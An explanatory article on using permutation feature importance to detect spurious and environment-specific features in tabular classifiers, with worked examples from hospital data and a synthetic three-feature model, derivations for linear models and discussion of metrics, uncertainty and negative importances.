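# Permutation feature importance as a test for spurious and environment-specific features in tabular classifiers

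## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a spurious or environment-specific feature?

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained model depends on one column of a data table. An analyst shuffles the values in that column and records how far the model's score falls. People mostly use it to rank features, but it can also help check whether a model will work in a new setting. For example, an analyst can run it on records from the hospital that supplied the training data, then on records from a different hospital, to find columns that help the model at the first hospital but not at the second.

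Tabular data has one row per case, such as a patient or a loan application, and one column per feature. Another column holds the label, which is the answer the model should predict, such as whether the patient survived or the loan was repaid. A classifier is a model that takes a row's features and returns one of a few labels. A loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse, for instance the share of rows the classifier gets wrong. A score grows as predictions get better, and the simplest is accuracy, the share of rows the classifier gets right. Since a model can partly memorise its training rows, developers score it on held-out data, which are rows not used in training.

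An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a time period or a collection procedure. The source environment supplies the training data, and a target environment is any other in which the model is tested or used. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's performance in an environment as its average loss over that environment's joint distribution of features and labels. A model's accuracy is therefore defined only for a particular environment. A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distributions of source and target.

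### Stable, spurious, environment-specific and shortcut features

*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. It is 88% accurate on its own hospital's data but 62% accurate at a partner hospital, because it relies on the day of the week. Weekend triage at the first hospital concentrated severe cases, so the day predicted readmission there, but the pattern did not hold where triage worked differently. Day of the week is a spurious feature in this case because it predicts the label in the source environment for reasons that do not hold in others. The paper gives no source for the case, so it is safest to treat it as an illustration.

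A stable feature is one whose relation to the label holds in every environment considered. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give the formal condition for a set of features V, a label Y and any two environments e and e′:

P_e(Y | V) = P_e′(Y | V)

White blood cell count is a reasonable candidate for a feature whose association with the outcome holds in every environment considered, because infection and leukaemia raise it wherever the patient lives. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, followed patients of two large Boston hospitals and found that 94.3% of those with a normal count were alive three years later, against 87.9% of those with a high count. But an association can change between environments even when the feature is not an artefact of record-keeping. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept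 Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, found that respiratory failure had a weaker association with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant arrived.

In the same Boston records, the hour at which a blood test was ordered predicts survival. Patients with a normal blood count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, compared with 93.0% for those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% for those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Agniel and colleagues attribute this to hospital routines, since doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Another hospital may have different routines, and data from two hospitals in one city cannot show how widely the pattern holds.

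An environment-specific feature is one whose values, or whose link to the label, belong to particular environments. A site code is the plainest example. The data for the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition on breast-cancer detection, accidentally included such a feature in the patient identifiers. Perlich, Melville and colleagues, who won the competition, noticed that the identifiers fell into separate ranges (*Breast Cancer Identification*, 2008). The cancer rate was 36% among patients with identifiers below 20,000, 1% between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% above 4,000,000. The winners suspected that the ranges came from different institutions. The organisers later explained that they had pooled examples from different time periods to get more positive cases.

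A shortcut feature is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on. A table can contain many spurious correlations that a given model ignores. *UNMASK* (2026), which studies text classifiers, uses separate notation for the set of attributes that correlate with the label in the training data and the possibly smaller set that the trained model relies on.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) describes a model that relied on spurious features. The model used numerical features of an optimisation problem to estimate how likely one algorithm was to beat another. (It predicts a number rather than a class, but the same logic applies.) Both algorithms use only the order of the values they are minimising, so stretching those values without reordering them cannot change which algorithm wins. Yet after such stretching, the model's R², the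 share of variation it explains, dropped from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 both times. Much of the first model's 0.85 therefore came from information that the algorithms never use.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Some definitions are behavioural and describe a feature that works on the training distribution but fails under a shift. Others count any feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal. Permutation importance is computed from scores on data, so it bears most directly on the behavioural definitions.

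### What changes between environments

A feature's distribution can change while its meaning stays the same. In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston replaced its record-keeping software, and the item code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. For a model that treats each code as a column, the old heart-rate column was empty from then on, though the link between heart rate and death had presumably changed very little. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor (0.5 is guessing). The AUROC of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29. When the researchers merged codes for the same clinical quantity, the largest fall was 0.06.

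The link to the label can also disappear, as with the day of the week at the partner hospital. Zuo and Wang note that changes in measurement or reporting practice can weaken a feature that stands in for something not measured directly.

The link between a feature and the label can also reverse, which is worse, because the model then takes evidence for one label as evidence for the other. *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026) tested a reversal by adding an artificial column to four standard datasets. In training, the column's values centred on 1 for positive rows and 0 for negative rows; at test time, the values for positive rows centred on −1 instead. On a heart-disease dataset, logistic regression had a test accuracy of 0.49, while TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on millions of synthetic tables, kept 0.87. On a dataset of law students, TabPFN's accuracy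 also fell, to 0.21. However, values around −1 were rare in training, so the experiment changed the column's distribution as well as reversing its link to the label.

These changes are usually called covariate shift when the distribution of the features, P(X), changes but the label's dependence on them, P(Y | X), stays the same, and concept shift when P(Y | X) changes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives revised treatment protocols as a cause of concept shift, and describes joint shifts, where several parts of the distribution change at once, as the most realistic category.

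A pure concept shift changes the relationship between features and labels but leaves the features themselves unchanged, so detecting it requires labelled rows from the target. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) demonstrates this by swapping the class labels of test rows without altering their features. Accuracy collapsed, while a detector that monitors the features stayed at its no-shift baseline. The only exception was the Covertype dataset, where the sampling had slightly altered the features.

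Zhang and colleagues stress that many shifts have no effect on a particular model and that some even raise its performance. The review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* supports this. Across 82 studies of intensive-care models, AUROC was on average only 0.037 lower at new hospitals than at the hospitals where the models were developed, but individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391.

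### Why held-out data from the source cannot expose a shortcut

Evaluating a classifier on held-out rows can reveal memorisation but not reliance on a spurious feature, because those rows come from the same environment as the training rows and contain the same spurious correlation. A model that uses the correlation therefore scores higher on them.

In the KDD Cup, the pattern in the patient identifiers also held in the competition's test data, so testing did not expose models that relied on it, and using it helped Perlich and colleagues win. Deleting the identifiers would not have solved the problem. The team tested whether the 117 ordinary features could predict which of four patient groups an image region came from, using only regions without cancer so that differences in cancer rates could not reveal the group. The features predicted membership in two of the groups, with AUROCs of 0.865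 and 0.75. Every entrant's model could therefore infer a patient's group to some extent, and with it the group's cancer rate.

Nestor and colleagues measured how much shuffling data across years overstates a model's performance. Their random forest predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.82 when rows from all years were shuffled together. When they trained it on past years and tested it on the following year, the AUROC averaged 0.76 and varied widely from year to year.

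Testing a classifier in a second environment is the obvious remedy, but such tests are rare. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Of these, 17 validated their models in another region or institution, 4 used an independent cohort, and 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test.

Even a proper external test gives only one number per model. A fall from 88% to 62% could come from a shortcut, a different mix of patients or a renamed column, and the number does not identify the column at fault. Importance scores are calculated for each column, but calculating them only on source data brings back the original problem, because causal and spurious features may look equally important within one environment, as Vlontzos and colleagues observe.

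### Using, predicting, causing

People often confuse whether a model uses a feature, whether the feature predicts the label, and whether the feature causes the label. Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

The readmission model kept using the day of the week at the partner hospital, where the day no longer predicted readmission as it had at home. A model can also ignore a feature that predicts the label, perhaps because other columns carry the same information. Whether a model uses a feature is a property of the model, but how well the feature predicts the label depends on the environment and can change even if the model doesn't.

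Features in medical records often predict an outcome without causing it. Agniel and colleagues found that the presence of a laboratory order, whatever the result, was associated with survival for 233 of 272 common tests. For 118 of the 174 tests on which they compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did, although the timing of an order does not make a patient ill. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, say that non-causal associations can be legitimate for prediction. But a model that uses them risks depending on local custom. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* makes the same point about missing values, which are informative because clinicians choose whom to test and can tie a model to one institution's practice for the same reason.

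### A running example

In a small artificial example, the label is 0 or 1, each in half of the rows. The three features are also 0 or 1 and are independent of one another given the label. C1 and C2 are stable, and each equals the label in 80% of rows in every environment. S is spurious, and equals the label with probability s, which is 0.9 in source environment A, 0.5 in target environment B and 0.2 in target environment C. S is therefore positively associated with the label in A, unrelated to it in B and negatively associated with it in C.

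The best classifier for A adds the log-odds from each feature, because the features are conditionally independent given the label. The labels are balanced, so the prior log-odds are zero. A feature that equals the label with probability p contributes ln(p / (1 − p)) towards the value it takes, which is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 for each of C1 and C2, and ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20 for S. If C1 and C2 agree, their combined 2.77 outweighs S and the classifier predicts their shared value; if they disagree, their contributions cancel and it predicts the value of S. The best classifier in A is therefore a majority vote of the three features.

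S affects the classifier's predictions only because the stable features predict the label imperfectly. If C1 always matched the label, the best classifier would not need S. According to *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023), the most common hypothesis about why models rely on spurious features is that the invariant features predict the label only partly, or less well than the spurious ones.

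Suppose the same classifier is used, without retraining, in another environment, where S is right in a fraction s of rows. C1 and C2 are both right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of rows, and the vote is right in all of these regardless of S. Exactly one of them is right in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 of rows, where the vote is right only when S is. Both are wrong in the remaining 0.04, so the vote is wrong too. Accuracy is therefore 0.64 + 0.32s.

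| Environment | S equals the label | S equals C1 | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (source) | 90% | 74% | 0.928 |
| B (target) | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| C (target) | 20% | 32% | 0.704 |

C1 alone would score 0.80 in all three environments. The vote scores higher than that in A, the same in B and much lower in C. Held-out rows from A would not reveal these drops, however many were used. Checking each column separately would not reveal them either, because S is 1 in exactly half of the rows in every environment. Only S's agreement with the label and with the other features changes.

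Tanaka and colleagues call a feature spurious when, beyond what the core features carry, it carries information about the target in training but none in deployment. S meets this definition in target B but not in target C, where it is still informative but its relationship to the target is reversed. A classifier trained in C would count S's vote in reverse and score 0.896.

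## How is permutation importance computed?

To compute permutation importance, an analyst needs a trained model, a table of labelled rows and a score. The model stays the same throughout and only the table changes. The following steps, for a column j, come from scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a popular Python library:

1. Compute the model's score s on the table as it stands.
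2. Shuffle the values in column j among the rows, leaving the labels and all other columns in place.
3. Compute the model's score on the altered table.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, starting from the original table each time, to get the scores s_1 to s_K.
5. Subtract the average of these K scores from s.

importance of j = s − (s_1 + … + s_K) / K

For a loss, the original value is subtracted from the value after shuffling, so a positive importance still means the predictions benefit from the feature. Shuffling keeps the column's values, and so its mean and range, but breaks the match between each value and the rest of its row, including the label. If the model ignores the column, its predictions don't change and the importance is exactly zero. Shuffling can also raise the score, which makes the importance negative.

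In the running example, the majority vote of C1, C2 and S has an accuracy of 0.64 + 0.32s, where s is the share of rows in which S equals the label. Shuffling S in source environment A makes it independent of the label, so s falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and accuracy falls from 0.928 to 0.80. The importance of S is the difference, 0.128.

Shuffling C1 leaves two informative features, C2, which is right in 80% of rows, and S, which is right in 90%. Both are right in 72% of rows and exactly one is right in 26%, so accuracy is 0.72 + 0.26/2 = 0.85 and the importance of C1 is 0.078. C2 has the same importance by symmetry. The spurious feature, S, therefore has the highest importance of the three in the training environment, and its score of 0.128 does not show that it is spurious.

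### From random forests to any model

*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the method. A random forest trains each of its decision trees on a random sample of the rows, leaving some "out-of-bag" rows that were not used to train that tree. Breiman used these rows instead of a separate test set. He shuffled one column among each tree's out-of-bag rows and ran those rows through the tree. Each row then received the class with the most votes from the trees that had not trained on it. Breiman compared these classes with the true labels and reported the percentage by which the error rate had risen.

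Breiman trained a random forest to classify 435 members of the US Congress as Republicans or Democrats from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error rate, and a forest trained on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. In a diabetes dataset, the eighth variable had the second-highest importance, yet adding it to the top-ranked variable only reduced the error from 29.7% to 29.4%, because the two carried some of the same information. A feature's importance to an existing model can therefore differ a lot from how much it would improve a new one.

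According to *The HPFOREST Procedure*, part of SAS's statistical software manual, Breiman and Adele Cutler dropped the error rate as the loss in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They instead recommended the margin, which is the predicted probability of the true class minus the highest predicted probability among the other classes. Most authors now compute the importance for each tree and average the results.

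*Breiman and Cutlers Random Forests for Classification and Regression* (Breiman, Cutler and colleagues, 2024), the manual of the R package randomForest, describes such a per-tree version. By default, the package shuffles each column once and divides the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. An analyst who wants the fall in accuracy itself has to turn this scaling off.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs to the whole model, so their version works for any model that returns predictions, not only tree-based ones. For a forest, the result can differ from the per-tree average, because a shuffle may change some trees' predictions without changing the majority vote.

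### Model reliance

Fisher and colleagues also defined the quantity that the procedure estimates. They call it model reliance rather than importance, to make clear that it describes how a model achieves its accuracy. Take two independent rows, a and b, from the same environment. Let X1 be the feature of interest, X2 all the other features, Y the label and L the loss of a model f. The original loss is the model's expected loss on an intact row, and the switched loss is its expected loss on row b when the value of X1 comes from row a:

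e_orig = E[ L(f, (Y, X1, X2)) ]

e_switch = E[ L(f, (Y_b, X1_a, X2_b)) ]

Fisher and colleagues define model reliance as the ratio e_switch / e_orig, and mention the difference e_switch − e_orig as an alternative under which many of their results still hold. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means the loss doubles. In environment A, shuffling S raises the majority vote's error rate from 0.072 to 0.20, and shuffling C1 raises it to 0.15. The ratios are therefore 2.78 and 2.08, and the differences are 0.128 and 0.078.

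Within one environment, the ratio and the difference rank features in the same order because the original loss is the same for every feature. The original loss changes between environments, so the ratio can change even if shuffling causes the same number of extra errors. The ratio is also undefined for a model that makes no errors. The scikit-learn formula uses the difference.

A single shuffle tries only one way of reassigning the values. Fisher and colleagues average over every pair of different rows in a table of n rows:

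ê_switch = 1 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} L(f, (y_j, x1_i, x2_j))

Pairing every row with every other row takes n(n − 1) predictions, or 999,000 for a table of 1,000 rows. Their faster alternative splits the table into halves and gives each half the other's values of X1, which takes about n predictions. For a column with few distinct values, such as S, an analyst can get the all-pairs result with fewer predictions by predicting each row once for every possible value and weighting the losses by how often each value occurs in the other rows.

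The all-pairs estimate is unbiased for a fixed model, meaning that it is right on average over samples of rows. Each term combines the feature value of one row with the label and other features of a different, independent row, as the definition of the switched loss requires. Each term therefore has expected value e_switch, and so does their average.

The formula leaves out pairs that match a row with itself because they would contribute the original loss. An ordinary shuffle leaves one row with its own value on average, so its importance estimate averages (n − 1)/n times the formula's value. This error is 1% with 100 rows and negligible with thousands.

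The proof requires a model chosen independently of the rows, and it applies only to that model. Another model with almost the same accuracy might rely on S much less. Fisher and colleagues use the term "model class reliance" for the range of reliance across all such models.

### The formula for linear models

For a linear model fitted by least squares, the importance under squared loss has a simple formula. Let the model be f(x) = β_0 + β_1x_1 + … + β_px_p, and let e_i be the residual of row i, its label minus its prediction. If shuffling column j replaces the value x_ij with x′_ij, the residual becomes e_i − β_j(x′_ij − x_ij), and its square is

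e_i² − 2β_j e_i(x′_ij − x_ij) + β_j²(x′_ij − x_ij)²

The first term is the original loss, so the importance is the average of the other two. Over all possible shuffles, x′_ij averages to the column's mean, x̄_j, which turns the middle term into 2β_j e_i(x_ij − x̄_j). Least squares makes the residuals on the training rows sum to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature, so this term averages to zero over the rows. The last term contains the squared gap between two values drawn at random from the same column, which is on average twice the column's variance. This leaves

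importance of j = 2β_j² Var(x_j)

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the same result as a sum over rows instead of an average. The formula contains only the feature's own coefficient and variance, so for given coefficients, correlations with other columns do not affect it. Hooker and Mentch show that this does not hold for more flexible models.

The factor of two arises because shuffling both removes the column's information and adds wrong values that vary as much as the real ones. Replacing every value with the column's mean would only remove the information, which would raise the loss by β_j² Var(x_j). The wrong values raise it by the same amount again.

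For this reason, importances can add up to more than the model's score, so they are not shares of it. In an example from the scikit-learn manual, a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes with an R² of 0.356 on held-out rows. The four largest importances are 0.204 for a blood measurement, 0.176 for body-mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex, which add up to 0.524.

On rows from another environment, the residuals may be correlated with the feature. The middle term then adds 2β_j Cov(e, x_j) to the importance. A change in the relationship between the feature and the label can therefore change the importance even if the coefficient and the column's variance stay the same.

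### Accuracy, AUROC or log loss

Permutation importance can be computed with any score, but different scores can give very different results. Accuracy depends only on the predicted labels, and AUROC only on the order of the predicted probabilities. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

If the classifier in the running example returns probabilities based on its summed log-odds, its importances in environment A are as follows.

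| Score | Importance of S | Importance of C1 | S relative to C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.128 | 0.078 | 1.6 times |
| AUROC | 0.174 | 0.040 | 4.3 times |
| Log loss | 0.457 | 0.131 | 3.5 times |

Accuracy understates how much the model's probabilities depend on S. In rows where C1 and C2 agree, shuffling S has no effect on accuracy, but it can change the probability the model gives to their shared value, which is 99% if S agrees with them and only 64% if it doesn't. Log loss reflects this change, and AUROC does if the change alters the ranking. Accuracy alone would therefore miss much of the model's reliance on S when the probabilities matter, for instance when doctors see them as risk scores.

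Different metrics give scores on different scales, so only comparisons within a row of the table make sense. The choice of metric can also change which features stand out. In the diabetes example, scikit-learn prints a feature if its importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. Sex passes this test under R² and mean squared error but not under mean absolute percentage error.

Accuracy is an especially poor metric for permutation importance when one class is rare. If 5% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is 95% accurate, and shuffling any column leaves its accuracy unchanged. Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, explain why the problem also affects less extreme models. A forest trained on such data predicts the rare class only for a very specific pattern of values. Shuffling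 a column seldom creates that pattern, so predictions for rows of the common class hardly change. It can easily destroy the pattern in rows of the rare class, but there are too few of these rows to change the overall error rate much.

Janitza and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 15 informative features and 50 noise features. They varied the smaller class from 50% to 1% of rows. With balanced classes, importances based on the error rate and on AUROC separated informative features from noise about equally well. With 500 rows and 1% of them in the smaller class, the error-rate version did no better than chance, while the AUROC version still separated them to some extent. With 1,000 rows, neither version got much worse until the smaller class fell below 10%.

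AUROC compares pairs of rows, so it has no value for a single row. Formulas that start from the loss on each row, including those of Fisher and colleagues, therefore do not apply to it directly. Janitza and colleagues point out that a forest trained on unbalanced data still favours the common class, whatever score the analyst uses afterwards. They also accept that the error rate is the right choice for measuring how many more errors the model would make.

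### Training rows or held-out rows

An analyst can shuffle a feature's values in the training rows or in held-out rows. On training rows, the importance includes whatever the model has memorised. If a flexible model has learned to recognise patients by a unique identifier, shuffling the identifier would make its predictions much worse on the training rows but not on new patients, for whom the identifier was never useful. The scikit-learn manual suggests that features important on training rows but not on held-out rows may be causing the model to overfit.

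Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, require importance to be measured on held-out rows, because the estimated losses are otherwise biased. But Fisher and colleagues prove a limit on the estimation error that holds for all models in a class at once, so the same data can be used for training and measurement if the class is simple enough and the dataset large enough. Few analysts can check that condition for a large forest or neural network, so held-out rows are the safer choice.

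The model should also predict reasonably well on those rows. The scikit-learn manual warns that a feature with low importance for a bad model could be very important for a good one.

Impurity importance, a common alternative for decision trees, uses only the training data. Each split divides the training rows into groups with less mixed labels, and a feature's impurity importance is the total reduction in mixing from all the splits that use it. Features with many distinct values offer more places to split, so they tend to score too high, and an overfitted tree can give a high score to a feature that has no predictive value on new rows. Impurity importance is also less useful for finding spurious features because it stays the same wherever the model is used, whereas an analyst can recompute permutation importance on labelled rows from any environment.

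### How precise is the estimate?

Shuffling is random, so each repeat gives a slightly different result. The scikit-learn function returns all of the results, and its manual gives each average with a standard deviation. Every repeat uses the same model and the same rows, so this standard deviation reflects only the randomness of the shuffling and is not a full margin of error.

Suppose the test set in the running example has 1,000 rows from A. The importance of S measured from a single shuffle has a standard deviation of about 0.009. Averaging over 100 shuffles reduces this to about 0.0009. But a different sample of 1,000 rows from A would contain more or fewer cases in which S decides the vote correctly, and this adds a standard error of about 0.008 that more shuffling can't reduce. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) also found that the size of the evaluation set contributed more variance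 than the number of permutations.

Molnar and colleagues estimate this second kind of error from each row's average loss over the shuffles minus its original loss. The squared standard error is the variance of these differences divided by the number of rows. For S, the difference is 0.5 in the 28.8% of rows where C1 and C2 disagree and S is right, −0.5 in the 3.2% where they disagree and S is wrong, and 0 elsewhere. With 1,000 rows, the 95% confidence interval around an estimate of 0.128 runs from 0.112 to 0.144. With 100 rows, it runs from 0.078 to 0.178 and overlaps with the interval for C1, so a small test set may not be enough to tell which feature matters more.

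These intervals still describe only one trained model. A model trained on a different sample from the same environment might rely on S more or less. To measure this variation, Molnar and colleagues retrain the model about 15 times on resampled data and compute the importance each time on the rows left out. The retrained models share many training rows, so they are more alike than independently trained models would be. As a result, the usual variance formula gives intervals that are too narrow. In simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true average importance only 21% to 68% of the time.

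The variance formula contains 1/m, where m is the number of retrained models. A correction that adds the ratio of test rows to training rows to this 1/m raised the coverage to between 59% and 99%. More retraining did not help, because it narrowed the intervals without adding new data. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) cite a more recent recommendation in *xplainfi* of 25 rounds, each with nine times as many training rows as test rows.

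Whether to retrain the model depends on which kind of importance is being measured. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm, and to the true relationship in the data. If a hospital wants to know whether its current classifier relies on the day of the week, it needs only the importance to that fitted model, which is measured without retraining. A developer who wants to know whether a training method tends to produce classifiers that rely on the day of the week needs the importance to the learning algorithm.

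### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a pre-trained network that predicts labels for new tables without further training. The analyst gives it labelled rows (the context) and rows to predict (the queries). The network's parameters never change, so the network together with one context is the equivalent of an ordinary trained model.

Shuffling a column in the queries keeps that combination fixed, so it measures model reliance in the usual sense. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Architecture Alignment with Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* to test whether the models ignore useless features. They added columns with no information about the label to 42 real datasets, shuffled one of these columns in the queries and measured how far the predictions moved. With seven useless columns for every original one, the typical movement was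 more than 8.5 times as large for TabDPT as for TabPFN v2. Adding the columns also reduced median R² by 0.071 for TabDPT and by 0.001 for TabPFN v2. Movement in the predictions is not quite permutation importance, because predictions can move without getting worse on average.

Shuffling the column in the context instead breaks the link between the feature and the label in the labelled examples, so the result resembles retraining an ordinary model on a scrambled column. It measures how well a new predictor would do without the feature, rather than how much the current one relies on it. To test for a shortcut in another environment, an analyst should therefore leave the source context unchanged and shuffle the column only in the target queries.

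The standard code runs unchanged on tabular foundation models, but it is slow because prediction is the slow step. In an example from *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, with 700 context rows and 300 queries, the calculation took 104 seconds on a laptop. The model had to predict the queries 26 times, once for the reference score and five times for each of five features, with a new shuffle each time.

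Most of the waste comes from processing the context again for every shuffle. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the original TabPFN the context rows interact with one another, while each query interacts only with the context. With n context rows and q queries, there are n(n − 1)/2 + nq interactions. For 700 context rows and 300 queries, 26 separate runs need about 11.8 million interactions. Putting all 26 copies of the queries into one run needs about 5.7 million and gives the same predictions, because the queries do not affect one another. Memory limits how many copies fit in one run.

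Leaving a feature out altogether also takes much less computation with a tabular foundation model, which only has to be run again without that column, than with an ordinary model, which has to be retrained for every feature removed. In timings from *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, leaving features out took about as long as permutation importance for the foundation model TabICL, but ten times as long as permutation importance for a random forest.

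## What does a negative importance mean?

A negative importance means that the model scored better after the shuffle than before it. This can happen by chance, because the importance of a feature that makes no difference on average varies around zero from one sample to the next. It can also happen because the model uses the feature in the wrong direction on these rows. For example, a model might predict a higher risk of death for patients with high values of a blood test, in a hospital where those patients are more likely to survive. Shuffling then removes information that was making the predictions worse.

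Analysts often consider only the first explanation. *ggRandomForests* (2016), which introduces an R package for plotting random forests, takes a negative value to mean that noise is more informative than the real variable, and ignores variables with negative or near-zero importance. This makes sense when selecting useful features, but in a search for shortcuts it discards the clearest warnings. *Modelling predicts differences in chimeric antigen receptor T-cell signalling* goes further, stating that these scores "cannot be negative", on the grounds that breaking a feature's link to the output is highly unlikely to improve predictions.

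### Why real negatives are rare on source data

That claim is true of the best possible model for an environment, ignoring sampling error. Shuffling turns the column into random noise, so the model's predictions then depend only on the other columns and on chance. On average, such predictions cannot beat those of the best model with access to every column. *Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models* defines a feature's importance as the expected squared difference between the true average label for a row and the true average label after a random draw replaces the feature. A square cannot be negative, so only an estimate of this quantity can fall below zero.

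Real models are not the best possible, and Fisher and colleagues point out that model reliance, their ratio of the shuffled loss to the original loss, can be below 1. Their example is a model that treats a feature as positively correlated with the label when the correlation is negative. They also explain why such a model is usually a poor choice for the data. Suppose the best model in the same class has a reliance above 1. If reliance changes smoothly as we gradually change the bad model's parameters into the best model's, it must equal 1 at some point, where the model gains nothing from the feature. If the loss is also convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, the loss at that point is no higher than the bad model's.

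Training that minimises loss on source data will therefore seldom produce a model with a truly negative importance on that data. But the argument compares models within a single environment, and training did not minimise loss in the target, so a truly negative importance is much more plausible there. Such a value shows that the source model is not the best one for the target.

### The sign for a linear model

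For a linear model and squared loss, the sign of the importance follows from a short calculation. Let the model predict g + βx, where x is the feature of interest, β is its coefficient, and g is the intercept plus the contributions of all the other features. Let R = Y − g be the part of the label that the other features leave over. If x′ is a shuffled value, the losses before and after shuffling are

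E[(R − βx)²] and E[(R − βx′)²]

The R² terms are the same in both. The β²x² and β²x′² terms also have the same average, because shuffling does not change the column's distribution. Only the cross terms differ. Since x′ is unrelated to R, the average of Rx′ is E[R]E[x], and the change in loss is

2β(E[Rx] − E[R]E[x]) = 2β Cov(R, x)

Now let V be the variance of x in the new data, and let b be the slope of R on x there, which is Cov(R, x) / V. This gives

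importance = 2βbV

Fisher and colleagues' formula for the ratio leads to the same result. Training fixes the coefficient β, while b and V depend on the environment. On the training rows of a least-squares model, b equals β and the importance becomes 2β²V, as in the previous section. On other data, b can take any value. Since V is positive, the importance is negative exactly when β and b have opposite signs.

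Replacing every value of x with the column's mean in the new data, x̄, changes the loss to E[(R − βx̄)²], and the same expansion gives

change in loss = 2βbV − β²V = β(2b − β)V

As on the training rows, the two results differ by β²V, the extra loss from the wrong values that shuffling adds. The table compares them for β = V = 1.

| Slope b in the new data | Change in loss from shuffling | Change in loss from using the mean |
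|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as in training) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.25 (much weaker) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 (vanished) | 0 | −1 |
| −0.5 (reversed) | −1 | −2 |

A feature whose signal has vanished has zero importance, not negative importance. Its values are already noise with respect to R, so shuffling them only replaces noise with more noise. Using the feature still hurts the model, because the loss would fall by 1 if every row had the feature's mean value instead. Permutation importance cannot detect this harm because the shuffled column raises the loss as much as the original does.

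With a slope of 0.25, the importance is positive even though the feature makes the predictions worse. The model predicts better with the real values than with shuffled ones, but it weights them four times as heavily as it should, and it would predict better still if each value were replaced by the feature's mean. This happens whenever b lies between zero and half of β. A positive importance in a new environment therefore shows that the feature's slope still has the sign the model learned, but not that using the feature improves the predictions.

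The same problem can affect a classifier's probabilities. In the running example, the classifier adds log-odds from C1, C2 and S on the assumption that S equals the label in 90% of rows. In an environment where S equals the label in only 70% of rows, the log loss is 0.422, and shuffling S raises it to 0.650, so S has a clearly positive importance. But setting S to its mean of 0.5, where it contributes nothing to the log-odds, lowers the log loss to 0.374, because the classifier gives S too much weight. The log loss is lower with S fixed at 0.5 whenever S agrees with the label in fewer than about 74% of rows, but the permutation importance of S stays positive down to 50%.

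S still improves accuracy, however. When S is right in 70% of rows, the majority vote is right in 86.4%. Without S, the classifier would have to guess whenever C1 and C2 disagree, and would be right in 80%. So S helps a user who needs only the predicted label, but harms one who reads the probabilities as risks.

Mean replacement is a useful second check, but the average of several site codes may be the code of an unrelated hospital or of none, and a decision tree's prediction from it could be arbitrary. An alternative that avoids impossible values is to predict each row many times with different values from the column and average the predictions before computing the loss. For a linear model, this gives the same result as using the mean. Marginal SAGE, which Burk and colleagues include in their software, removes features this way, but it does so for many combinations of features and then averages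 the results.

### What a zero means

If a model ignores a column, every shuffle gives an importance of exactly zero. If the model uses the column but the column no longer helps predict the label, individual shuffles give small positive and negative importances that average out near zero. An analyst can tell these cases apart by counting how many predictions change when the column is shuffled.

In the running example, shuffling S changes the majority vote in 16% of rows on average in every environment. C1 and C2 disagree in 32% of rows, and in half of those the shuffled value of S differs from the original. In source environment A, the vote goes from right to wrong in 14.4% of rows and from wrong to right in 1.6%, so the importance is 0.128. If S were unrelated to the label, each kind of change would occur in 8% of rows and the importance would be zero, even though the classifier would use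 S just as much.

An average of zero can also hide opposite effects. Suppose S equals the label 90% of the time in one ward and 10% of the time in another, and each ward supplies half of the target's rows. Shuffling S across the whole table gives an importance of zero, but calculating the importance separately for each ward gives 0.128 and −0.128. The target is therefore worth splitting by any grouping that could plausibly matter, such as ward or year, before concluding that a feature makes no difference.

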